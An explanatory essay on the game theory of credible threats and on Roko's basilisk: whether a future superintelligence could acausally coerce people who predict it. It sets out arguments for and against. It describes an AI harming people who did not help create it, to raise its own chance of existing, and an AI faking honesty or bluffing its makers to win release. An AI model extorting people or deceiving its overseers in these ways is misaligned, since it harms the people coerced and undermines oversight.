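# Could a superintelligence credibly threaten agents who can model its decisions?

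## What makes a threat credible

In game theory, a credible threat is one that its target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry out. Many threats are not credible. Harming someone who has already refused a demand usually leaves the threatener worse off, because the harm comes too late to change the refusal. A target who sees this may ignore the threat. Economists and strategists studied this problem in the 1950s with strikes, price wars and nuclear deterrence in mind, and they found several ways to make such threats credible.

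A newer version of the question is whether a superintelligence, meaning an agent far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, can credibly threaten targets who can model its decisions. If a target can predict what the threatener would do after a refusal, a real readiness to do harm might benefit the threatener, since the target would see it and give in. Some writers conclude that a superintelligence could threaten others in this way even without sending them a message, as in the argument that a user named Roko posted to the forum LessWrong in 2010. Others think that it would only bluff, or that it would have no reason to threaten a target who would firmly refuse. All these positions draw on the older theory of threats and on a dispute among philosophers about what rational choice is.

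### Four quantities and a threshold

A threat, in what follows, is a declared or predictable policy of harming the target if it refuses a demand, at some cost to the threatener. Four quantities describe it:

- g, the threatener's gain if the target complies
- k, the threatener's cost of following through, that is, of inflicting the harm after a refusal
- d, the target's cost of complying
- h, the harm to the target

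Let g = 50, k = 5, d = 10 and h = 100. If the threatener makes no threat, both sides get 0. Otherwise there are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | +50 | −10 |
| Target refuses, threatener follows through | −5 | −100 |
| Target refuses, threatener lets it drop | 0 | 0 |

The cost k separates a threat from a warning. Schelling (1980) reserved the word "threat" for acts that the threatener would prefer not to carry out when the time came. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them if the trespasser stayed. For extortion, *Extortion and trade negotiations* adds that surrender must be the threatener's best outcome and must leave the target worse off than if there had been no threat. The numbers above meet both conditions.

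Now take the target's choice. Complying costs it 10 for certain. Refusing costs it 100 if the threatener follows through and nothing if it does not, so with a probability p of follow-through, refusing costs p × 100 on average. The target does better to comply when

p × h > d, or p > d/h.

Here the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. A target that puts the chance of follow-through at 15% should comply, even though it thinks the threatener is very probably bluffing.

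Daniel Ellsberg named this threshold the "critical risk" in lectures he gave in Boston in 1959. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) described a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or accept. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, works through the opening case, a New York bank robbery in which a woman passed the teller a note threatening harm unless he filled a bag with cash. Suppose the teller loses 20 by complying, 100 by resisting if she carries out the threat, and nothing by resisting if she does not. The critical risk is then 20/100, or one in five.

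Schelling derived the same threshold in different notation. He set the target's payoff at 1 for a safe refusal, 0 for compliance and −X for harm, and found that the probability of harm has to exceed 1/(1 + X). In the example above, a safe refusal leaves the target 10 better off than complying, and harm leaves it 90 worse off. X is therefore 9, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), which is again 10%.

### Why the threat fails in a single encounter

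Whether p ever exceeds 10% depends on the threatener. Suppose the two agents meet only once, each knows the other's payoffs, and nothing outside the encounter matters to either. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last move first and then the earlier ones in reverse order.

If the target refuses, the threatener makes the last move. It gets −5 if it follows through and 0 if it drops the matter, so it drops the matter. The target can work this out before it chooses. It concludes that p is zero and that it would lose nothing by refusing and 10 by complying, so it refuses. The threatener can work that out at the start, so it has no reason to make a threat.

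The result is the same even when k is only 0.01. Threatening greater harm doesn't help either. At h = 1,000, the target's threshold drops to 1%, but p is still zero.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains how early game theory obscured the difficulty. John von Neumann had shown how to reduce a game with several stages to a single stage, in which the players simultaneously choose complete plans. In the single-stage version of the example, the plans "harm if refused" and "comply" form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. The target does best to comply because refusing would bring harm, and the threatener loses nothing by its plan as long as the target complies. But when the game is played in stages, the threatener would abandon its plan if the target refused. Myerson credits Schelling with pushing later theorists,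 including Reinhard Selten, towards solutions that account for the order of moves.

A threat can lack credibility even when it would hurt the target more than the threatener. In the example, carrying out the threat would hurt the target twenty times as much as the threatener, and the threat still fails. Schelling rejected the common assumption that this imbalance makes a threat credible, as does Slantchev (2014) in *National Security Strategy*. Schelling also points out, in *The Art of Commitment*, that the damage to the threatener need not matter much if the target believes the threat.

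The threatener's cost does matter when a threat might fail. Suppose a threatener has somehow made sure that it will follow through, and the target complies with probability q. The threat is worth making if 50q is greater than 5(1 − q), which means q must be above 1/11, or about 9%. The relevant comparison is between the threatener's possible loss, k, and its possible gain, g. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats between powerful agents, lists a high ratio of gain to loss first among its rough conditions for effective extortion. It also lists the "hurts the target more" condition, which deserves less weight for the reason Schelling gave.

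### Binding oneself

The backward argument assumes that the threatener can still choose what to do after a refusal, so the most direct way to make a threat credible is to give up that choice. Schelling's simplest example is a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, so that the other driver has to yield. A threatener can also hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so.

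A threatener that cannot make backing down impossible can still make it worse than carrying out the threat. Suppose it deposits a stake of 6 with a third party, who will keep the stake if the target refuses and the threatener does nothing. After a refusal, the threatener would lose 5 by carrying out the threat and 6 by doing nothing, so it would carry out the threat. The target foresees this and complies, and the threatener collects its 50 and gets the stake back. Any stake larger than k is enough. As Schelling noted, the stake effectively turns the threat into a warning, because the threatener would now want to act if the target refused.

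A commitment of this kind works only if the target learns of it in time. It must also hold after the target refuses, when both sides would gain by undoing it because the target would escape the harm and the threatener would save its 5. If the third party might return the stake for a small fee, the target has less reason to believe the threat. Schelling therefore advised threateners to leave as little room as possible for judgment about when the threat applies.

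The target can also visibly commit to refusing before the threatener commits, in which case a threat can only lead to the outcome neither wants. When both sides can submit conditional plans at the same time, the theory does not determine who wins. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, prove that in such a two-player game any outcome can be stable if it gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. In the running example, both compliance and an unpunished refusal meet that condition.

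### Reputation

A threatener that expects more encounters has a second reason to follow through. If it loses 5 by carrying out a threat today, the loss is worthwhile if it raises the chance of one later compliance, worth 50, by more than ten percentage points. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court over a small claim more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has later cases to consider. He also suggested breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the threatener can carry out the first few if they are refused and show that it means the rest.

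Myerson is more exact about what reputation requires. In his example, two players first play a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each gains by being aggressive whatever the other does. They then play a second game with two equilibria, a friendly one worth 50 to each and an aggressive one worth 20 to each. Each player can threaten to be aggressive in the second game if the other is aggressive in the first. The threat is credible because mutual aggression is an equilibrium of the second game, so neither player does better by being friendly once both expect aggression. The threat is also large enough to deter, since a player who is aggressive in the first game gains 20 there but loses 30 in the second. If the second game were another prisoners' dilemma, the threat would be useless, because both players would be aggressive in it whatever had happened in the first.

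So reputation is of little use to a threatener who will never need to impress anyone again. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that showing commitment in advance may be quite difficult when the threat can only be carried out long after the conflict is over. The essay also notes that following through can damage a reputation, because it marks the threatener as uncooperative and puts off possible trading partners. It suggests that this damage probably outweighs the gain in fear and respect in most cases, but describes this as far from certain.

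### Leaving something to chance

Because the target's threshold is d/h, the threatener does not have to make the harm certain. Schelling built his account of the "threat that leaves something to chance" on this. In one example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, and the driver accelerates until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver creates a risk of crashing that neither of them fully controls, so he never has to decide to crash. The hitchhiker can believe in that risk without believing that the driver wants to die.

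Schelling had nuclear strategy in mind. The Soviet Union might well doubt that an American president would deliberately start an all-out war over a small incursion, but it could still fear that a limited war would get out of hand. McDermott, writing more recently on nuclear brinkmanship, lists human emotion as one source of chance in such a crisis. Schelling considers a threat that carries a 5% risk of general war. In the running example that risk would be too low, since the target complies only above 10%, but it would be enough if h were more than 200. The threatener shares the risk, however, since the car may crash while the hitchhiker is still deciding.

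A smaller probability of harm also limits the damage from misunderstandings. Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of failing for an unrelated reason, such as a garbled message. Threatening certain harm is then worth 25 − 2.5 = 22.5 to the threatener, and threatening an 11% chance of harm is worth about 24.7. The difference is slight because k, the threatener's loss from carrying out the harm, is only 5. If k were 80, the threatener would lose 15 on average by threatening certain harm but still gain 20.6 by threatening an 11% chance of it.

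### A visible disposition to retaliate

The backward argument also assumes that the threatener looks only at its payoffs at the time, which isn't true of people with a strong desire for revenge. If someone values retaliation at more than the 5 they lose by retaliating, k is in effect negative, and following through needs no further explanation. Ellsberg's techniques for making threats plausible include leaving the victim unsure of what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational. Schelling considered the tactic of faking a thirst for revenge, though he thought it came most easily to "the truly revengeful".

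The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that a temper can be useful even though it drives people into damaging quarrels, because others are slow to cheat someone they know has one. This works only if they can recognise the temper beforehand, from signs that are hard to fake, such as facial expression and tone of voice. If anyone could fake these signs, bluffers would do so, and the signs would no longer be evidence of a temper.

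The philosopher David Gauthier tried to explain credible threats without relying on emotion. In a 1984 paper on deterrence, he argued that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate because forming it deters, then it is also rational to act on that intention when deterrence fails. Many philosophers found this hard to accept, and Gauthier himself later gave it up for threats. "Assure and Threaten" (1994) argues that it is rational to stick to a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Keeping a promise often passes that test, but carrying out a failed threat doesn't, because the threatener ends at −5 and would have been at 0 without the threat.

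### Prediction and Newcomb's problem

Frank's signs of temper give the target a rough way of predicting the threatener. A more capable target might read the threatener's decision procedure, or run a close model of it, and see directly what the threatener would do after a refusal. The threatener would then need no stake or reputation to be credible. The target would comply if the threatener would follow through and refuse if it was bluffing, provided that the target's model could tell the difference.

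But this does not explain why a rational threatener would be committed. After a refusal it still faces a choice between −5 and 0, however well the target has predicted it. Whether it can be rational to take the −5 depends on one's theory of rational choice. The standard case for comparing such theories is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

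Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. It recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already acted and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The same reasoning applies after a target refuses a demand. Harming the target cannot change its prediction or its choice, and would lower the agent's payoff by 5. A causal agent therefore does not carry out the threat, and a target that can predict the agent knows this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that targets might ignore threats from purely causal agents, and compares this to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. A causal agent would not pay once it was safe, so the driver leaves it in the desert. Such an agent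 can still use any remedy that works in advance. It will deposit the stake of 6, or alter itself into an agent that follows through, if it can do so before the target makes its prediction, because either step would then cause the target to comply.

In logical decision theories (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory), an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out early versions around 2009. In Newcomb's problem, these theories recommend taking only the opaque box. If the predictor made its forecast by accurately modelling the agent's procedure, an agent that takes one box finds $1,000,000 in it, and an agent that takes both gets only $1,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value as long as the forecast is right more than 50.05% of the time. A threatener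 that reasons this way compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. If targets predict its policy accurately and respond to that prediction, a policy of following through earns 50 and a policy of backing down earns 0. The threatener may therefore adopt the first policy, and it would then lose 5 if a target did refuse. The target can reason about policies too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that an updateless target might choose to ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. Against a target that refuses whatever it predicts, the policy of following through earns −5.

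## The case that a superintelligence could threaten those who predict it

### Roko's post

Roko made the best-known argument that threats can work through prediction alone in a LessWrong post of 23 July 2010, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post within hours and banned the topic for more than five years. *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article hostile to LessWrong, preserves the post's central passage.

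Roko was writing about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. The Singularity Institute, LessWrong's parent organisation, was still discussing the proposal at the time. About 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI might save many of them, so it would want people to create it as early as possible. People who knew about the risk of human extinction could help by giving money. Roko suggested that the AI might therefore have committed itself to harming those who knew of the risk and gave less than all their disposable income, so that anyone who foresaw this would give more. He thought the policy would especially affect people who had considered it, because the AI could influence only those with some idea of what it would do.

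Roko meant this as an objection to building such an AI. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post that corrects press accounts of the affair, a commenter in the original thread said such threats would turn people against the institute rather than bring in donations. Roko agreed, said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and proposed changing the design so that the AI could not use negative incentives on people who work to reduce extinction risk. Other commenters quickly rejected his argument, both as a reason to oppose the institute's work and as a reason to support it.

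### Alice and Bob

Later accounts reduce the argument to two agents. Alice lives first and Bob comes into existence afterwards, and each knows the other's source code exactly. Bob would like Alice to leave him a large sum of money. Events run in this order:

1. Alice reads Bob's code and works out what he will do if she complies and if she refuses.
2. She leaves the money or keeps it.
3. Bob comes into existence and learns what she did.
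4. Bob harms Alice or leaves her alone.

The payoffs here are the same as in the running example. If the target complies, the threatener gains 50 and the target loses 10. If the threatener harms the target, the threatener loses 5 and the target loses 100.

If Bob follows causal decision theory, his threat fails. Harming Alice at the fourth step can't change what she did at the second, so he would leave her alone. She sees this in his code at the first step and keeps the money. Bob also can't deposit a stake or alter himself in advance, as other causal agents might, because Alice makes her prediction before he exists.

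Logical decision theories give a different answer, for the same reason that they recommend cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Suppose each copy gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other copy gets nothing. A causal agent defects because defecting pays more whatever the other copy does, so both copies get $1. A logical agent recognizes that both copies must make the same move, so it compares $10 with $1 and cooperates.

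Bob can regard Alice's model of him as a copy of this kind. To predict what he will do after a refusal, Alice runs the part of his code that decides this. Bob will run the same part at the fourth step and get the same output. If the output is "harm", Alice predicted harm and left the money, so Bob has 50 without harming anyone. If the output is "leave her alone", she predicted that and kept the money, so Bob has nothing. A logical Bob therefore chooses "harm", even though Alice has already acted by then. This is an acausal threat, which works only through the parties' predictions of each other, without any message.

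Anyone who accepts that copies should cooperate can't dismiss Bob's threat merely because the harm would come too late to cause anything, since one copy's cooperation doesn't cause the other's either. This is the argument's main strength, and it explains why the argument arose among people already working on alternatives to causal decision theory.

Even if Alice is unsure whether Bob will exist, she does better to comply whenever she thinks the chance is above 10%. This assumes that she is sure he would follow through, and that her payment doesn't affect whether he comes to exist.

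### Choosing among policies

The idea had a precursor in Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, a post of March 2010 that describes a model Yudkowsky had presented at a Singularity Institute workshop. A baron demands money from a countess and threatens to reveal their affair, which would ruin them both. He has four policies, because he can reveal it or stay silent if she pays, and reveal it or stay silent if she doesn't. For each policy he asks what she would do if she knew he had adopted it. With the payoffs of the running example, the same procedure gives these results:

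| Threatener's policy | Target's best reply | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never harm | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Harm only after a refusal | Comply | 50 | −10 |
| Harm in either case | Refuse | −5 | −100 |
| Harm only after compliance | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The threatener picks the second policy, the only one that gains it anything. The harm it would suffer by following through doesn't enter into that row, because the target complies and the threatener never has to follow through. In Armstrong's example, revealing the affair would leave the baron 100 worse off, and the money is worth only 10 to him. Armstrong adds that the baron could promise to ruin himself in any number of further ways without changing the result.

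This depends on the countess never making a mistake. A threatener that would lose 100 by carrying out its threat and gain 10 from compliance needs its targets to comply more than about 91% of the time. If it would lose 5 and gain 50, it needs them to comply only about 9% of the time. A threat that would ruin the threatener is therefore as good as one that would do it little harm when prediction is perfect, but much worse when prediction can fail.

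The model also assumes that the target is weak. The countess treats the baron's policy as a fixed fact that she can't influence, and the baron makes his calculation only if her code shows that she will treat it that way. Armstrong notes that the two programs, as he wrote them, might perform badly or loop forever against other agents. The model therefore shows that a threatener can exploit a target who reasons like the countess, but it leaves open whether a rational target would reason that way.

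### Dropping the benevolent AI

Bob's motives don't matter to this argument, as long as he wants something that Alice can provide. Roko made his AI benevolent to give it a motive, since an AI that values human lives would want to start saving them early. The AI's benevolence is also the easiest part of his argument to attack, because an AI that harms people for giving too little hardly seems to be acting on humanity's values. *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as putting the probability that a friendly AI would do this at about zero.

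Later versions assume only that the AI has some goal and that it can pursue that goal better if it exists, which is true of almost any goal. They don't require the AI to be benevolent, so Yudkowsky's reply about friendly AI doesn't affect them.

Such threats require the AI to reason in an unusual way. If it demands help in creating it, the threat benefits it by raising its chance of existing. But by the time it has to decide whether to follow through, it knows that it exists. To give that benefit any weight, it has to judge its policy as if it did not yet know this. Updateless decision theory recommends judging policies this way, but causal decision theory does not.

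### A defence from 2026

The LessWrong user Horosphere published a long defence of the later version on 26 April 2026. Forum voters received it poorly. Most of it is replies to objections, and three of them give reasons to think the threat could work.

Critics object that no human could model a superintelligence in enough detail to predict it. Horosphere answers that nearly all of such a mind is irrelevant to the decision in question, which depends on a short piece of reasoning: people who foresee the policy will make the AI more likely to exist, the AI gains more from this than it loses by following the policy, and so it should adopt the policy. A human can follow this reasoning, just as a child who has learned long multiplication can predict what a computer will give for 37 × 24 without knowing anything else about the computer. The comparison holds only if the reasoning determines what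 the AI does. Horosphere concedes that if the AI could work through the reasoning and then discard the result, the human would have been wrong to think it sound.

Another reply is that the AI could lose less by following through only in rare cases, picked by some random feature of the world. This is close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. In the running example, if the threatener always follows through, at least 9% of targets must comply for the policy to benefit it overall. If it follows through after 11% of refusals, just above the target's threshold, only about 1% must comply. With a harm of 1,000 instead of 100, it could follow through after 1.1% of refusals and benefit overall if little more than one target in a thousand complied. However, a low rate makes the target's task harder, because the target must distinguish a threatener that follows through 1.1% of the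 time from one that never does.

The remaining reply is that even a slight increase in the AI's chance of existing could justify the resources it uses to follow through. Suppose that following through uses up a millionth of everything the AI would ever control. If its chance of existing would otherwise be 10%, the policy benefits the AI if it raises that chance above about 10.00001%. Horosphere uses the figure of a millionth for something different, the share an AI should expect to lose to other superintelligences that might attack it for harming the people who created it. Horosphere doesn't claim to know whether the gain would exceed that loss, but finds it very plausible.

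The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the threat makes the AI more likely to exist. Horosphere's evidence is that many people find the idea deeply disturbing and some of them seem likely to act on it, but the post gives no figures for how many have. Distress is also poor evidence that a threat is credible. According to *Roko's basilisk*, some people have felt it while being fairly sure the argument was silly. Frightened people may also do the opposite of what the AI wants, as the commenter on Roko's post pointed out. If the threat leads more people to oppose the AI than to help it, it lowers the AI's chance of existing and isn't worth making, even if it takes no resources.

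### Which demand to obey

Some critics compare the argument to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and backs the request with an enormous and very improbable threat or promise. A common answer to the mugger is that the opposite outcome is about as likely, so the two cancel out. Horosphere replies that the cases differ because a superintelligence might well arise on the target's own planet within a few decades and a preference for existing is easy to predict, whereas nothing favours the mugger's story over its opposite.

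But people might build many different AIs, and helping to create one could make the others less likely to exist. One of those others might harm people for having helped its rival. The target therefore has to compare the risk of refusing with the risk of complying. If each carries a 0.1% chance of the same harm, the target gains nothing by complying, however great the harm is. Horosphere answers that AIs able to compete through prediction could also cooperate through it and settle on one demand.

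They might equally settle on a norm against harming anyone. Horosphere finds that possibility comforting and hard to dismiss, but suspects the norm might cover only minds able to take part in the bargain, much as humans leave animals out of theirs. Neither suggestion rests on evidence about how superintelligences would bargain, so neither gives the target much reason to expect one demand rather than another.

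Horosphere's post concludes that a rational person who had already thought about the argument in depth would choose to speed up AI progress. In replies to comments, Horosphere claims only that the possibility of such a threat can't be ruled out or treated as negligible, and says that whether an agent should respond to one depends on whether the reasoning holds in its situation and on what the agent values. These claims are too weak to support the post's conclusion, because the risk of complying can't be ruled out either. Horosphere also guesses that nobody has a very powerful counterargument, but the lack of one would not show that the threat works. It works only if every step from the AI's choice to the target's prediction holds, so a critic needs to refute only one step.

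### The premises

The version in which a future superintelligence demands help in creating it needs all of the following premises.

| Premise | In dispute? |
|---|---|
| The target thinks it likely enough that the superintelligence will exist | Partly: estimates differ, though the probability only has to exceed the target's threshold |
| The threat makes the superintelligence more likely to exist | Yes: it may provoke opposition instead |
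| The superintelligence reasons as logical decision theories recommend, even about predictions that came before it | Yes |
| The target can tell a committed threatener from a bluffer | Yes: critics say that no human can, so the superintelligence would simply bluff |
| The reasoning that the target has modelled settles what the superintelligence does | Yes: it might discard the result |
| The target complies when it predicts harm | Yes: a target could refuse whatever it predicts |
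| The target knows which demand to obey | Yes: rival AIs could make opposite demands |
| The harm reaches the target, or a copy that the target cares about | Yes, if the target has died by then |

The third premise raises two difficulties. One is whether a superintelligence would come to reason this way. An AI that began with causal decision theory might alter itself to influence later targets, but it would have no reason to do so for targets who had already made their predictions. Horosphere replies that this objection assumes a causal standard of usefulness, and that an AI which counts all the possible worlds where it might exist would see a benefit. But an AI that follows causal decision theory doesn't count worlds that way, and the reply gives it no reason to start. The premise is more plausible for an AI that reasoned this way from the beginning.

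The other difficulty is that logical decision theories are unfinished. They require an agent to ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives. For a fixed program, this means supposing something mathematically false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's account of functional decision theory, observes that they don't explain how to work out probabilities under such a supposition, and that they identify this as the theory's main open question. The gap matters little when Alice has Bob's exact code, because his procedure and her model of it plainly give the same output. But when the target has only a rough model of a superintelligence, the theory doesn't settle whether a different choice by the superintelligence would have changed that model.

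The last premise matters because the superintelligence might arise long after the target's death. In some versions, it harms a simulation of the target instead. *Roko's basilisk* objects that an accurate simulation would need an enormous amount of information about the person, most of which would no longer exist. It adds that the threat has no force for people who don't regard a copy's experiences as their own. Such people might still care about a copy as they would about a stranger, so this objection may only weaken the threat. The objection doesn't apply to a target who is still alive when the superintelligence appears.

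### Prediction without an order in time

Several of these premises apply only to the story about a future AI and its creators. The more general claim is that an agent gains the power to commit itself whenever another agent predicts it accurately and takes its policy as given. The table of four policies would stay the same if Alice and Bob were alive at the same time, or if Bob were older. Bob's best policy would still be to harm only after a refusal, and he would need neither a stake nor a reputation to make it credible.

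Armstrong compares the baron to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, whose conditional policy is to fill the opaque box only for agents that will take that box alone. The agent can't answer with a conditional policy of its own and can only choose between one box and two. Yudkowsky called the position that the baron and the predictor share a "superior epistemic vantage". Armstrong argues that two agents can't both hold it over each other, because each would have to be right in thinking that the other took its policy as fixed. But a third agent can hold it over the threatener. In his example, the countess's brother, an archduke, promises to harm the baron if the baron either threatens her or reveals the affair. If the baron takes that policy as given, he stays silent.

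This advantage does not depend on greater intelligence. A two-line program could have it over a much more capable target, since anyone can predict what two lines of code will do. A superintelligence would be better than any human at predicting its targets, but its threat also requires them to predict it. The target can gain the same advantage if its own policy is easy to read. If Alice's code shows that she always refuses, and Bob takes that as given, his best choice is never to harm her.

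## The case that the threat would be empty

A threat works if the target believes it, whether or not the threatener would carry it out. Someone can therefore accept that the idea of a threatening superintelligence might influence people, but deny that such a superintelligence would harm those who refused. Yudkowsky took this position in a 2014 statement, four years after he deleted Roko's post. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reprinted the statement in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), an FAQ for people distressed by the subject. Raemon still thought it was a fairly good explanation of why such threats don't work on humans.

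### Harm that comes too late

The most obvious obstacle, according to Yudkowsky, is that the superintelligence would gain nothing by carrying out its threat. The target would already have refused, so inflicting the harm would only use up resources. He restates this objection in terms of causal decision theory, which he describes as the academic standard. The objection is decisive for an agent that follows that theory, however well the target can predict the agent and however great the harm.

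Yudkowsky doesn't rely on this objection because he rejects the theory behind it, causal decision theory. Under that theory, two rational agents should also defect against each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He notes that many other people have disputed this conclusion, and says most of their arguments implicitly count against the objection too. One LessWrong user illustrated the causal view with a diagram in which no arrow leads from the later harm back to the target's decision. That is true, but in Newcomb's problem no arrow leads from the agent's choice back to the predictor's forecast, and agents that take one box still get the million.

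The objection does weaken the threat for a target who doesn't know how the superintelligence would reason. Suppose the target gives a 30% chance that it would reason as logical decision theories recommend, and is sure that a causal agent would leave everyone alone. The probability of harm then can't exceed 30%. In the running example, the target does better to comply when that probability is above 10%, so the threat would still succeed if a logical agent followed through after more than a third of refusals. Doubt about decision theory therefore doesn't necessarily remove the threat, and a critic needs an argument that applies to logical agents as well.

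### Being believed is enough

Yudkowsky's main argument is that a threatener wants its targets to believe the threat but would then prefer not to carry it out. He compares this with secret defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player wants its opponent to believe it will cooperate if and only if the opponent does. If the opponent believes this and cooperates, the player can defect and get $15 instead of $10, using the payoffs from the earlier example of two copies.

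| | Prisoner's dilemma | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| What the deceiver wants the other side to believe | "It will cooperate if and only if I do" | "It will harm me if and only if I refuse" |
| What the belief brings | The other player cooperates | The target complies |
| What the deceiver really does | Defects | Leaves refusers alone |
| What the deceiver gains by this | $5 | 5 for every refusal |

Secret defection leaves the other player worse off than cooperation would have, but a target that gives in to a bluffer loses the same 10 it would have lost to a committed threatener. The bluffer does better than the committed threatener only when the target refuses, because the bluffer doesn't carry out the threat. In both cases, though, the deceiver benefits from the other side's belief without giving up what it would take to make that belief true.

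The same difficulty arises with promises. Imagine an AI that asks its makers to release it, and offers in return to spend half the universe on things they value. The makers think there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word, and decide that a quarter of the universe on average is good enough. But they can't distinguish it from an AI that would break the promise, so they would release that AI too, and it would end up with twice as much as an honest one. Honesty doesn't help the AI get released, because the makers' decision doesn't depend on it. An honest AI has good reason to show its makers that it is honest, but any AI has an even better reason to fake the signs, as people would fake a temper if they could.

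In the same way, a threatener gains nothing by following through unless the target's choice depends on whether it would. Yudkowsky thinks no human can create that dependence. He wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target worth harming, even if they tried. He allowed that two AIs that knew a great deal about each other might overcome the corresponding obstacle to cooperation. A commenter on Raemon's FAQ agreed about humans but worried about the period after AI exists, when Yudkowsky's reassurance would no longer apply.

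### "Sufficient detail"

Yudkowsky had already set this condition in 2010, in an angry comment on Roko's post, which is preserved in LessWrong's wiki article, also titled *Roko's basilisk*. He told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in "sufficient detail" to give them a motive for real blackmail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know enough detail to do so, and wasn't sure that he did himself.

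Some outsiders took the comment and the ban that followed as proof that he believed Roko. He later explained that Roko's version had always seemed obviously wrong to him, but he had feared that someone might find a variant without its flaws, and he saw no benefit in publishing the idea. So his position changed less than it might seem. He held in 2010 that a threat needs a well-informed target, and by 2014 he was more confident that no human was informed enough.

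Yudkowsky also said in 2014 that there were further obstacles, which he chose not to describe in case someone found a way round them. Readers therefore can't assess these arguments. Horosphere, who defends the threat in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), finds it plausible that Yudkowsky has such arguments, but points out that he might also say so simply to reassure people.

### A chance below 1 in 10²⁴

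Before writing that defence, Horosphere had asked LessWrong users for a single clear reason not to worry about acausal threats. One person answered with a stricter version of Yudkowsky's argument. For harm to be worthwhile, the target's choice must depend on whether the superintelligence would follow through, and the superintelligence must be highly confident that it does. But a human's model of a superintelligence is far too crude to distinguish one that would really do harm from one that only seems, in the model, as if it would. As a rough test, the respondent suggested that someone who has only philosophized loosely about the question, without doing anything resembling mathematics, isn't close to having a good enough model, and the superintelligence would know it.

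The same person reported an exchange with Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky. Someone objected that the superintelligence might follow through even if it probably had no reason to, and asked whether it could push the chance of this below something like 1 in 10²⁴. Soares replied, "Flatly: yes." The reasoning is that a superintelligence would know, rather than guess, that the target could not tell a real threat from a pretended one.

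If the chance of harm were 1 in 10²⁴, complying at a cost of 10 would make sense only to avoid a harm greater than 10²⁵. But Soares's reply is reported second-hand, without a derivation, and it concerns how reliably a superintelligence could act on a conclusion it had reached. The argument can make harm very unlikely, but a human target who isn't certain the argument is right can't use a figure that low. Suppose the target thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake, and that if it does, harm would follow 1% of refusals. The chance of harm is then at least about 1 in 10,000, and complying would make sense to avoid a harm greater than 100,000.

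Horosphere treats a sufficiently extreme harm as outweighing everything else even at low probability. A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* objected that an outcome has to be likely enough, as well as bad enough, to matter. The commenter also suggested making the dispute more rigorous by writing a program that reasons its way into giving in to an acausal threat, then checking whether each step is valid. This would at least force the defender to specify what the target knows about the threatener and how.

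### Replies to the bluffing argument

Horosphere doubted that the target needs a high-fidelity model, one that reliably tells a committed threatener from a bluffer. As Horosphere remembered it, Yudkowsky had once suggested that it would be rational to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with an AI from another universe that cares only about making paperclips. On this view, if poor knowledge doesn't rule out this kind of trade, it shouldn't rule out threats either. But in his 2014 statement, Yudkowsky said that cooperation also requires strong knowledge of the other player. The incentives also differ. Both partners in a trade gain if each can see that the other will keep its side, so both have reason to make themselves easy to model. A target has no such reason to help a threatener prove that the threat is serious.

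Horosphere also considers how a superintelligence might bluff. It could run through the argument for harming refusers in an isolated part of its mind, much as a computer runs a program in a virtual machine, and then ignore the result. Horosphere thinks this might work under evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Having those thoughts would be evidence that people had once had them too. Under logical decision theories, Horosphere argues, the same reasoning determines what the human predicts and what the superintelligence does, so the superintelligence can ignore the result only if the human reasoned badly. The human may well have done so, because someone who infers from a general argument that a superintelligence would follow through would have inferred the same thing even if every superintelligence bluffed.

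A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* raised the simpler objection that the superintelligence might harm refusers just because it expects this to make people slightly more likely to help it. If the harm took very little effort, even a tiny increase in that likelihood could make it worthwhile, as in Horosphere's argument about the AI's chance of existing.

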